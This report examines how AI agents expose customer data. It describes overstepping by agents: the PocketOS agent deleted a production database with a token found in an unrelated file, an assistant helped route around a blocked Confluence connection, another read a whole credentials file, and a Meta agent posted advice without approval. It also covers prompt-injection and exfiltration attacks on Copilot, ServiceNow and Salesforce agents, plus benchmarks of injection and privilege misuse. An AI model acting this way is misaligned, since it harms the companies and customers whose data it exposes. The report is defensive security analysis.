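An agent with few permissions can still be dangerous if it can ask a more powerful one for help. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported this problem in the agents of ServiceNow, which makes software for running support desks and internal services. By default, agents on the same team could discover one another and pass work to each other.

In the attack, an outsider or a low-ranking employee writes instructions into a field of a record. Later, an employee with wider rights asks a simple agent to do something harmless with that record, such as sort it into a category. The agent reads the planted instructions, which require a tool it doesn't have, so it passes the job to an agent that has one. The second agent then reads or changes other records, using the rights of the employee who started the conversation rather than those of the person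 who wrote the text.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as designed, and it clarified its documentation. The reply is accurate in the sense that the feature is meant to let agents find help. But this means a company can't judge an agent by its own permissions alone. If the retailer had a ticket-sorting agent that could read only tickets but could call on the support agent, the ticket-sorting agent could reach the support agent's 2,000,000 records.

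### Malicious tools

Tools can also carry planted text. A model chooses a tool by reading descriptions of what each one does, which the tools' developers write. A malicious developer can include instructions that have nothing to do with the tool, and the agent reads them as soon as someone connects the tool, before any customer has written anything.

A malicious tool can also steal data without misleading the model, because the tool receives whatever the agent passes to it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on a connector that let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. The first 15 versions did only that, but the next one secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside account. If the retailer's agent had used it, the developer would have received every reply to every customer, even with the agent working correctly.

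The connector could take only what passed through it, so the retailer would have lost the contents of about 400 replies a day, not its whole database. A malicious tool that runs with the rights of its host program can expose more because, like the malicious skills that Chen and colleagues found, it can leak a credential and so expose everything that credential gives access to.

### The ways out

Zenity traces the image channel back to 2023. In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An email from outside led Copilot to put sensitive text into the address of an image. Microsoft's filter let the image request through because the address began with a trusted Microsoft domain.

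In 2026, many of the same researchers, now at the network company Cato, found three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Simonovich (2026) announced them in *ReLeak* on December 3, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how they worked. In one, Copilot again put data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched the image. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained such an address, and one of Microsoft's background services opened it. The third used the sandbox where Copilot runs program code, which was supposed to have no outside connection, but the researchers found ways around the restriction.

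In the first two cases, Microsoft's servers, rather than the employee's computer, made the request, so a company that inspected all traffic from its own offices would not have seen it. Microsoft's protection against planted instructions also failed to stop the attacks. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on September 17, the document route on November 11 and the image route on November 15. Cato knew of no customers affected by the attacks.

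Data can even leave through a service that has no connection to the attacker's servers. In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported that a shared internal service in ChatGPT had carried data from one account to another. An attacker with an ordinary account could read stolen data from such a service. A filter on outside addresses would not stop this, because the data would not go to one.

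| Outbound channel | What it needs | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | Software that loads images by itself, and an address that passes the filter | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SalesBleed, ReLeak |
| Link preview | A chat service that fetches links in order to display them | SalesBleed |
| Email | A sending tool with a free choice of recipient and no confirmation | Copilot Studio, PipeLeak |
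| Chat post | A posting tool, and a reader who is not entitled to the data | SalesBleed (deceptive messages only) |
| Generated file | A background service that opens addresses inside the file | ReLeak |
| Code sandbox | A gap in the sandbox's network restrictions | ReLeak |
| Shared internal service | A service that several accounts use and that does not keep their data apart | Check Point's ChatGPT finding |

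Email is the only channel in the table that a company would normally list as a way to send data out. The others are side effects of convenience features that show pictures or prepare previews. The person who connects an agent to the CRM may not know that many of these channels exist.

### How often injection succeeds

A single demonstration shows only that an attack can work, so researchers estimate how often attacks work by running many of them against many agents and counting the successes.

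*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such count, from a public competition. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, with goals such as unauthorized access to data or forbidden payments. Of their 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about 3%, but participants could keep trying, and for most of the forbidden behaviors, an attack succeeded against nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

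Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 shows that how often planted text succeeds depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic used an automated attacker that adapted its attempts to the model's responses. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200.

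These figures also say something about repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 17.8%, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and near certainty in 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was lower, so the attempts were not independent, and some test cases must have resisted all of them. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by repeatedly attacking one target. It fits better when an attacker sends the same text to many companies. A text that works on 1% of agents would succeed about ten times if an attacker entered it into 1,000 companies' web forms.

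GrantBox, a test environment from 2026, measures whether injected text makes an agent misuse its privileges. It connects the agent to real tools with real permissions, whereas many earlier tests used mock tools. The models recognized and blocked some direct attacks. They did much worse in carefully crafted scenarios, where attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average.

The results range from 0% to 85%, but they don't contradict each other because the tests differed in how many attempts attackers got, what they knew about the target, and what counted as success. GrantBox's average reflects what a careful attacker can do and would be far too high for random planted text. The competition's 3% includes many clumsy attempts. A company would get the most useful figure by testing its own agent with its own tools. The models in these studies are also no longer the newest.

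### Will better models solve the problem?

Some models already resist these attacks very well in some settings, as the coding result shows, and that is grounds for optimism. Developers can train a model on known attacks, and a more capable model is likely to be better at noticing that a sales lead should not be asking for a list of accounts. Defenses may improve the way spam filters did. Those filters were never perfect, but they became good enough for people to keep using email.

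In the competition, Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between how well an agent resisted attacks and how large or capable its model was. A more capable model is better at spotting a trick, but it is also better at carrying out a complicated malicious instruction that it has mistaken for a real one. Resistance seems to come more from specific training than from general ability, so a company can't assume that the next model will resist attacks better.

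Attackers also benefit from better models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato's researchers found the ReLeak attacks by using AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Better defenses have to be judged against attacks that are also improving, and an attacker can test at length in private before approaching a real target.

Some of the failures had little to do with the model's judgment. The Postmark connector copied emails that the agent was right to send. ForcedLeak depended partly on an expired domain that nobody had removed from a list of trusted sites. A better model might have refused to follow the instructions planted in the sales lead, but it could not have known who owned the domain.

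The strongest reason for doubt is that a lower failure rate can be cancelled out by wider access. For n attempts that each succeed with probability p, against an agent that can reach N records:

expected records lost ≤ n × p × N

Suppose the retailer's first agent fails against 10% of attacks and can reach 200,000 records. Each attack then exposes at most 20,000 records on average. A better model fails against only 1%, and the retailer, reassured, connects it to all 2,000,000 records. The average is still at most 20,000 per attack, but the most that a single attack can expose has grown tenfold, from 200,000 records to 2,000,000.

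An agent that misses one planted ticket in a thousand could expose the records of every customer the retailer has, and an attacker can submit a thousand tickets. The same miss rate in a spam filter would let only one unwanted message into an inbox. If the agent's credential opened only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, a successful attacker would get only his own address and orders.

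## How an agent gives records to the wrong person

An agent can expose a customer's data without any planted text. Someone asks for a record, the agent looks it up with a credential that can read every customer's records, and nothing checks whether that person is allowed to see it. Whether the person is a thief or an honest customer who mistyped an order number, the agent acts as a confused deputy, using its own access to fetch a record the person isn't allowed to see.

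Many websites have had a similar fault. The site checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the order is hers, so she can see a stranger's order by changing the order number in the page's address. If an agent has this fault, she can see the order by asking for it.

### Four checks on one request

Suppose someone writes to the retailer's support agent in the website's chat window and asks where order 58213 is and which address it is going to. Whether the agent can safely answer depends on four things:

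1. **Who is asking.** The retailer has to establish this with something only the customer has, such as a password or a code sent to the phone number on file. A name, an email address or an order number is weak proof, because other people may know it.
2. **Whom the agent acts for.** The lookup tool signs in with a service account, so the CRM sees the same caller whichever customer is writing. Unless the chat software passes on the customer's identity with each query, the CRM has nothing to compare the order with.
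3. **Which record the person wants.** Software has to compare the owner of order 58213 with the customer who is asking. Without that comparison, the agent returns the address of whoever placed the order.
4. **Who receives the answer.** The agent can find the right record for the right customer and still send it to an outdated email address, or to a new one that an impostor has typed in.

If an agent misidentifies the person asking, the later checks are useless. A stranger who passes as the customer Ana Ortiz, for example, will get her address because the software correctly confirms that the order belongs to her.

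Companies can leave some access checks to the model by instructing it to discuss only the customer's own orders. But the model can use only the text of the conversation and whatever its tools return. If the chat software doesn't identify the logged-in customer, the model has to rely on who the person claims to be. It could request a postcode and compare it with the record, but it would have to open the record before confirming the person's identity, and a postcode is easy to find.

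### An email address as proof of identity

In October 2025, AppOmni found that a stranger who knew a user's email address could operate ServiceNow's AI agents as that user. AppOmni named the attack BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's customers can let employees use its chatbot from other services, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. The chatbot checks a secret key from the other service, then links the person writing to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow had added new connections of this kind for AI agents, but their key was the same for every customer and never changed, and linking someone to an account required only an email address. An attacker could therefore bypass a company's normal login, including multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

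Impersonation alone did limited damage. The system didn't check who was asking, so the attacker could ask questions as an administrator. But he never saw the answers, because the chatbot sent them to a preset address he didn't control.

The attack became serious because an agent could also make changes. ServiceNow gave its customers an example agent that could create records in any table, and it was active even if a company had never connected it to a chat channel. AppOmni's researcher impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account with administrator rights. He then reset the account's password and logged in, so he could open the company's records himself without relying on the chatbot's replies.

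The agent asked for confirmation before making each change, but it asked in the same conversation, so the impostor could confirm his own request. A confirmation step protects against an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't verify who is making the request.

In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow said an attacker could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform." ServiceNow's permission rules still applied during the attack, but the system gave the attacker the impersonated user's permissions.

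AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the keys and removing the example agent. MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on January 12. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far. More usefully, it warns that companies may have built the same weakness into their own connections. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity when the chatbot links a person to an account, which would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage.

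### A support agent that sent reset links to strangers

Attackers exploited a missing check at Meta. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the company introduced an AI support assistant in March 2026 whose jobs included helping users who were locked out of their Instagram accounts.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a user could ask the tool to email a password reset link, but the system failed to check that the address the user gave matched the one on the account. It sent the link to whatever address the requester supplied. The requester could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

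The agent gave strangers a way into accounts that held contact details, dates of birth and private messages, though it didn't read out any records itself. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the strangers had accessed.

The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on May 31. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that Meta counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Some of the logins to those accounts may have come from the real owners, so the true number of hijacked accounts may be lower.

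The attacks became public when intruders defaced prominent accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the U.S. Space Force, after instructions for the attack circulated in Telegram channels. Meta said it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links already sent. The Next Web adds that more users reported two days later that they had lost their accounts, and that members of the same channels claimed the method still worked.

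Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code. This explanation suits Meta because it treats the incident as an ordinary programming error. It is also plausible, and a conventional web form with the same bug would have sent the same links. But Meta had connected an agent to a function that could start a reset for any Instagram account, and its safety depended on a check in separate code. A more cautious model might have flagged an unfamiliar address, but it couldn't have identified the address on file unless the system provided it.

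### Leaks between customers of a shared service

Data can also reach the wrong person even when everyone has logged in correctly. Many business services store the data of thousands of companies on the same systems and rely on software to keep each company's data separate. The software has to link every query to the right company and return only that company's data.

Asana, which makes software for planning work, had a failure of this kind in 2025. On May 1 it launched an MCP server, which let customers' AI tools query their Asana data. On June 4 it discovered a bug in the server. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana warned customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server. Nudge Security reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

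Asana confirmed the bug but said only that data might have been exposed. UpGuard notes that the bug did not involve an outside attack. According to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana took the server offline from June 5 to 17 and reset every connection to it, so customers had to reconnect.

Lyons, a reporter for The Register, notes that Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report. Such a leak can happen when a server saves the answer to each query so that it can respond faster the next time. If the server labels a saved list of open tasks with the question but not the company that asked it, the next company to ask the same question receives the first company's list, even though neither company's agent did anything wrong.

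A company can only limit how much data a bug like this could expose, because it can't find or fix the bug in its supplier's software. Asana's bug could expose only data the MCP user had permission to access, so connecting an account with access to one project put less data at risk than connecting an account with access to everything.

### What models do when nobody checks for them

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar et al., 2025) tested whether a model will withhold confidential data when the decision is left to it. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, filled a Salesforce test system with invented but realistic data and gave agents tools to query and search the records. Most of the test measured ordinary work, such as assigning support cases or checking price quotes, but part of it asked for information that the agent should refuse to give.

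The confidential questions covered three kinds of information held by a simulated company that sells to businesses, with 80 questions on each. The first kind was another customer's private data, such as the details of that customer's order. The second was internal figures, such as the average length of a sale, and the third was company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing rules. A second model, GPT-4o, classified each reply by whether the agent had clearly refused.

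With their standard instructions, the nine models refused between 0% and 2.1% of the confidential questions. Huang and colleagues then added instructions to decline all three kinds of confidential question. The table shows results for six of the models. "Conversation" means a simulated user revealed the request gradually over several messages. Task success is the average for two kinds of legitimate customer question, each asked in a single message.

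| Model | Refused, standard instructions | Refused, told to decline | Refused, told to decline, in conversation | Task success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% | 8.5%, 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 28.8% | 18.1%, 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% | 12.2%, 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 38.8%, 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 17.9% | 13.2%, 12.6% |
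| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 20.6%, 22.5% |

The added instructions described the three kinds of question in the test, but even in the best result, more than a third of the questions did not get a clear refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest task success but refused less than half as often as GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. Longer conversations lowered the refusal rate for seven of the nine models and left it unchanged for the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model's focus on the conversation makes the confidentiality rules less prominent.

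The paper also concludes that better confidentiality lowers task success, though the effect varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.7 percentage points, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 1.9. Across all nine models, average task success fell from 15.5% to 14.7% for single messages and from 20.1% to 17.6% in conversations. The largest loss was 11 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in conversations.

An agent that doesn't refuse a forbidden question may still leak nothing. The judge counted any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the agent searched for an order and didn't find it. These agents failed at most of their legitimate tasks, so they probably failed to answer some of the forbidden questions too. The published percentages also appear to combine all three kinds of question, since 0.4% corresponds to one question in 240. Only a third of the questions concerned other customers, and the models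 may have treated those more carefully than questions about pricing rules.

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a company can't use the figures to predict how an agent built on a late-2026 model would behave. Newer models may well refuse more often, especially when told to. A company can test its own agent by asking it 80 questions about other people's orders and counting how many addresses it reveals.

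### Whether the model or the database should decide

It may be reasonable to let the model help decide what to release, because database rules work on whole records or fields and can't interpret the text in them. If the staff notes in Ana Ortiz's record name a neighbor who complained about a delivery, a rule that lets customers read their own records would show her the neighbor's name. A model could detect the name and leave it out.

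A model can't tell from messages alone who is typing. Someone who knows a customer's email address and latest order can write exactly what that customer would write, and even a more intelligent model couldn't tell the two apart. Software with access to the login session can check whether the logged-in account owns the order. That check gives the same answer every time, whereas someone refused by a model can reword the request and try again.

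The database can also refuse a query before the model receives the record, so the agent has no record to reveal. Once a record is in the model's input, keeping it private depends on how the model responds to everything the person writes next.

The database should therefore limit what each person can see, and the model should be able to narrow that limit but never widen it. Telling the model to decline improper requests is still worthwhile, since on average it did little harm to the performance of Huang and colleagues' agents in single-message tasks. But these instructions shouldn't be the only protection for 2,000,000 records.

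A database check can still release records to the wrong person if the system has the wrong identity for the requester, as in BodySnatcher, or if the requester's permissions are too broad. Willison (2024) discussed companies that had held back workplace assistants because the assistants summarized documents that employees could open but shouldn't have been able to. An employee who asked what everyone earned might get an instant answer. Delegated access, which a later section covers, helps only if the requester's rights are correct.

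Strict rules will also turn away some people with a good reason to ask. A customer may have ordered without creating an account, or a daughter may be settling her late father's affairs. The retailer can pass these cases to its staff. If they make up 20 of 400 daily tickets and each takes five minutes, staff would spend 100 minutes a day on them. The agent could handle the other 380 with access only to the logged-in customer's record.

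## How agents overstep inside the organization that runs them

An agent can misuse its access even when nobody has planted any text and no stranger has asked for a record. An employee gives it an ordinary task, and the agent does more than the employee or the company wanted. In incidents from 2026, agents did this in four ways:

- They read more than the task needed.
- They used a credential that they had found, not one that someone had given them for the task.
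- They took another route after a system had refused them.
- They published something or acted without the approval that people expected them to get.

### Reading a whole file to get one line

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described two cases that the security company NordLayer had observed. In one, a quality assurance engineer told an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed a GitLab access token, and the project's instructions pointed it to the configuration file that held the token. The same file held passwords to the production systems that run the business, a token for the internal human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service.

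The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service. Reading the file was enough to send it, because when a model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads has to go there before the model can use it. An engineer who opened the file to copy the token would also have seen the passwords, but they would have stayed on her computer.

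Later the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that didn't contain the file. It then retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings the operating system passes to programs) and exposed more passwords. The assistant acknowledged the leak and rightly recommended replacing the credentials.

The file contained credentials, not customer records, and TechRadar does not report that anyone misused them. The severity of the leak depends partly on what the AI provider stores and who can read it. But a production password may give access to a customer database, so the company has to treat the password as compromised.

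The retailer's support agent could have a milder form of this problem. If a customer asks only for a delivery date and the lookup tool returns her full record, her payments and any staff notes about her go to the model's provider too. This would happen to 400 customers a day.

### Using a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume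 at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and did so with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains, but it allowed every operation that Railway's interface offered, including deleting production volumes. Crane said PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known this. A single request deleted the database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. At first, the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups.

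The agent deleted data, but nobody reported that customer data had left the company or that an outsider had read any. The case is still relevant because an agent that finds a powerful token and uses it for something nobody asked for could just as well cause a leak. For example, an agent setting up a realistic test database might use such a token to copy customer records into the staging environment, where more people can usually read them.

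PocketOS's excess ratio would also have been hard to calculate beforehand. The company could have listed every credential it had given the agent and still missed this one. The records an agent can reach include any it can open with credentials in the files it can read.

### Getting round a blocked connection

NordLayer's other case involved Confluence, where companies keep internal documentation. An employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from it, but the company's MCP connection appeared to prevent the assistant from opening the pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

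The employee proposed the detour, so this isn't a clear case of an agent ignoring a refusal on its own. The employee may have wanted only to save time, and may have been entitled to read the pages. But a security team that blocks a connection expects the block to hold. The team might have blocked this one to keep internal documents away from an outside model, and an employee who can read those documents in a browser would have no reason to suspect that. A new token also creates a second route to the documents, which the team may not be monitoring.

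The assistant could have replied that the block might be deliberate and that the employee should ask the security team. But refusal messages rarely include a reason, so "access denied" can look much the same whether someone blocked access on purpose or a setting is wrong.

### Acting without approval

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta caused a data exposure by giving wrong advice, though it didn't open any of the data itself. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyze the question, and the agent responded without permission. When an employee followed its advice, engineers gained access to large amounts of company data they weren't authorized to see, including sensitive user data, for more than two hours.

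Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. It confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". The two accounts are compatible if the data was readable but nobody misused it. The incident was still an exposure under this report's definitions.

Nik Kairinos, who heads the AI safety company RAIDS AI, pointed out that the agent needed no privileged access to cause this, only a person who trusted its answer. The employee made the change with their own permissions, so limiting the agent's credentials would have made no difference. A second engineer checking the change before it took effect might have caught the mistake, whoever had suggested it.

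Approving an agent's command can also save a password where the developer doesn't expect it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the agent then saves the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub. They exposed 2,539 real secrets in 1,994 repositories, including the owner's password for a medical records database.

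Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore this file. That protection fails if the developer turns the folder into a repository later or copies the project to another machine. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that developers had created the files and added them to their repositories by hand, according to *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026). But Apiiro counted 1,105 affected repositories, and in 539 of them Claude had co-authored the change that included the file. Both could be true, since a developer may have told Claude to save everything in the folder without checking which files were in it. Cherny also said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent such leaks.

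### How often agents choose more power than they need

Single incidents don't show how often agents overstep. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests involving email, online shops and files. The researchers ranked every skill and tool on five levels, from viewing information to bulk administration, but didn't show the models the ranks.

In the first part of the test, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and chose one for each of 600 requests. Often several skills would work. To count unread emails, for example, a model could choose a skill that only showed folder names and totals, or one that could manage the entire mailbox. In the second part, which had 1,543 requests, the researchers assigned a skill and gave the model its full documentation, including what the skill was not allowed to do. The model also saw every tool for that kind of work and had to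 list the ones it would call.

The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests in the first part and on 45.2% to 66.6% in the second. In the first part, failure rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. They were 3.3% to 16.7% when the wording made the necessary access fairly plain, and 75.3% to 87.3% when it suggested a broader job than the user needed.

Convenience had a similar effect. In the second part, failure rates reached 75.0% to 97.8% on requests for which a broader tool required less information. The retailer could easily create this situation by giving its agent one tool that opens a single record but needs an account number, and another that searches the whole CRM by name. If a customer signs her message "Ana" and gives no account number, the second tool is easier to use.

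These failure rates overstate the problem in several ways. They include empty and unreadable answers, which give the agent no access. GPT-5.5 had one of the worst failure rates in the first part, 51.2%, but its results for the three kinds of work show that it chose an overly powerful skill on only 30.5% of requests, the lowest rate of the ten models. In the second part, any tool outside the researchers' minimal set counted as excessive, even a harmless extra lookup. No model matched that set on more than 2.2% of the online shop requests, which suggests the scoring was unusually strict there. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers from the whole test and initially agreed on 193. The models also had no instruction to prefer less access, and no tool ran.

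*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines overstepping more narrowly in the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier. Each scenario gives the agent three standard tools and three with higher privileges, called risk tools, and any of the six can do the job alone. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent oversteps if it uses a risk tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

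GPT-5.2 chose a risk tool in 53 scenarios. It did so straight away in only 5 of them, and in 35 it did so after two different standard tools had failed. In scenarios about exposing too much data, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that companies can run themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in under 3% of all 544 scenarios but chose tools outside the minimal set in 56.0% of FORTIS's second part. Differences in scoring explain some of this gap, but the tool descriptions may explain more. One risk tool in the 544 scenarios is described as bypassing validation, while FORTIS presents its broad options as convenient. A model that avoids access that looks dangerous may still accept access that looks helpful.

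### Does it help to show the agent each tool's power?

If agents overstep because they don't know how much access a tool carries, a label could fix the problem. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October 2026. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

1. The model received no special information.
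2. An instruction told it to use the least privilege necessary, and to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level first.
3. A label on each tool showed whether it could read, write or administer, with a privilege cost from 1 to 10.
4. The model received both the instruction and the labels.
5. The labels showed a typical response time instead, to check whether any extra text would change the model's choices.

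In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The standard tools did this through the normal process, with validation and an audit log, and were labeled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4. The agent was also free to use one of the risk tools, which wrote directly to the employee database and was labeled "administer" with a cost of 8.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used a risk tool before trying all the standard ones. The last column shows how often each model completed the task without using a risk tool, first with no information and then with both the instruction and the labels.

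| Model | No information | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4%, 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8%, 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1%, 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9%, 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5%, 30.7% |
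| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8%, 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9%, 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9%, 20.0% |

The labels reduced early use of risk tools by every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never used them early even without the labels. Response times did not reduce early use by any model, so the reduction came from the content of the labels.

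However, the labels alone mostly delayed the problem. Across all scenarios, the labels cut Qwen3.5-397B's early use of risk tools by 19.3 percentage points but raised its later use by 15.1 points. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. With no information, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a risk tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then used the same risk tool. With both the instruction and the labels, it retried the first tool, which worked.

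Even with both, Kimi K2.5 used a risk tool at least once in 57.0% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that the labels are easy to add to enforced limits but cannot replace them.

Llama-3.1-8B's low rate in the table partly reflects a failure to finish the job rather than an improvement, because it often called tools that didn't exist after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a low rate, but it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The study counts that as an incomplete task, but a company worried about its customer data might prefer it.

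A real support desk would see lower percentages, because the test makes every standard tool fail on its first call. If the retailer's lookup failed on 2% of its 400 daily tickets and the agent turned to a more powerful tool after half of those failures, it would do so four times a day. The test also simulated the errors, ran each condition only once, and used labels that separated the two groups of tools perfectly, which a company's own labels might not.

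### Goals, missing rules or bad settings

Many of these cases fit the view that agents overstep because they pursue their goals too hard. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent may treat an obstacle as one more problem to solve. IBM's experts gave this explanation for tests in 2026 in which agents entered outside systems. The tool experiments also support it. If agents simply preferred more power, they would choose it from the start, but Qwen3-8B used a risk tool in only 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed. Parkinson and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B but did not run this comparison on the larger models.

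The deletion at PocketOS and the search through the environment variables fit this explanation, but the 10 readings of the configuration file don't, because nothing had gone wrong in those cases. The assistant followed the project's instructions to the file and read more of it than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop after errors, which shows that a model doesn't have to respond to failure by seeking more access.

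Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer emphasizes missing context more. He told TechRadar that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees, and that they don't retain rules between sessions. This explanation is persuasive for the blocked connection, since the assistant may not have had access to the reason for the block. It may also apply at Meta if nobody had told the agent to wait for approval.

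But agents also overstep when they have been given the rules. Crane said PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration. The models in FORTIS were given the skill's limits and still listed tools outside them. Noreika himself says that agents sometimes do things they were specifically told not to do. Rules in the prompt only reduce how often agents overstep, as the October study shows.

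In one small test, training a model to prefer less access helped only when the prompt also mentioned privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared a model before and after this training. With the ordinary prompt, the model chose tools with more access than it needed in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after. With an instruction about privilege, the rate fell from 41.2% to 37.9%.

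Ordinary configuration errors account for the most damage. The independent technology consultant Sam Newman described the PocketOS incident as a case of overly broad, long-lived credentials stored on disk, combined with an agent that did something unexpected. A token limited to internet domains could not have deleted the database. If the GitLab token had been in a separate file, the assistant would have had no reason to open the file containing the production passwords. These faults would also have been dangerous with a careless employee.

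They were not all the customer's fault, however, because PocketOS could not have corrected a permission it didn't know about. Crane argued afterwards that vendors should let companies limit a token by operation, environment and resource, and should store backups separately from the data they protect.

Configuration error also doesn't explain why the agent used a token that had been sitting in a file. A person working on the staging environment would probably not have searched unrelated files for a credential, and might have stopped to ask before deleting a volume. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, whereas people, Newman argued, make the same mistakes much more slowly and may notice partway through.

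## How agents reach customer records in other organizations

The agent at PocketOS used a token it found among its own company's files. In other incidents from 2026, agents working on research tasks or tests found ways into systems whose owners had no dealings with the people running the agents. Those owners had left a password publicly visible or an interface open.

### How an agent gets into a stranger's system

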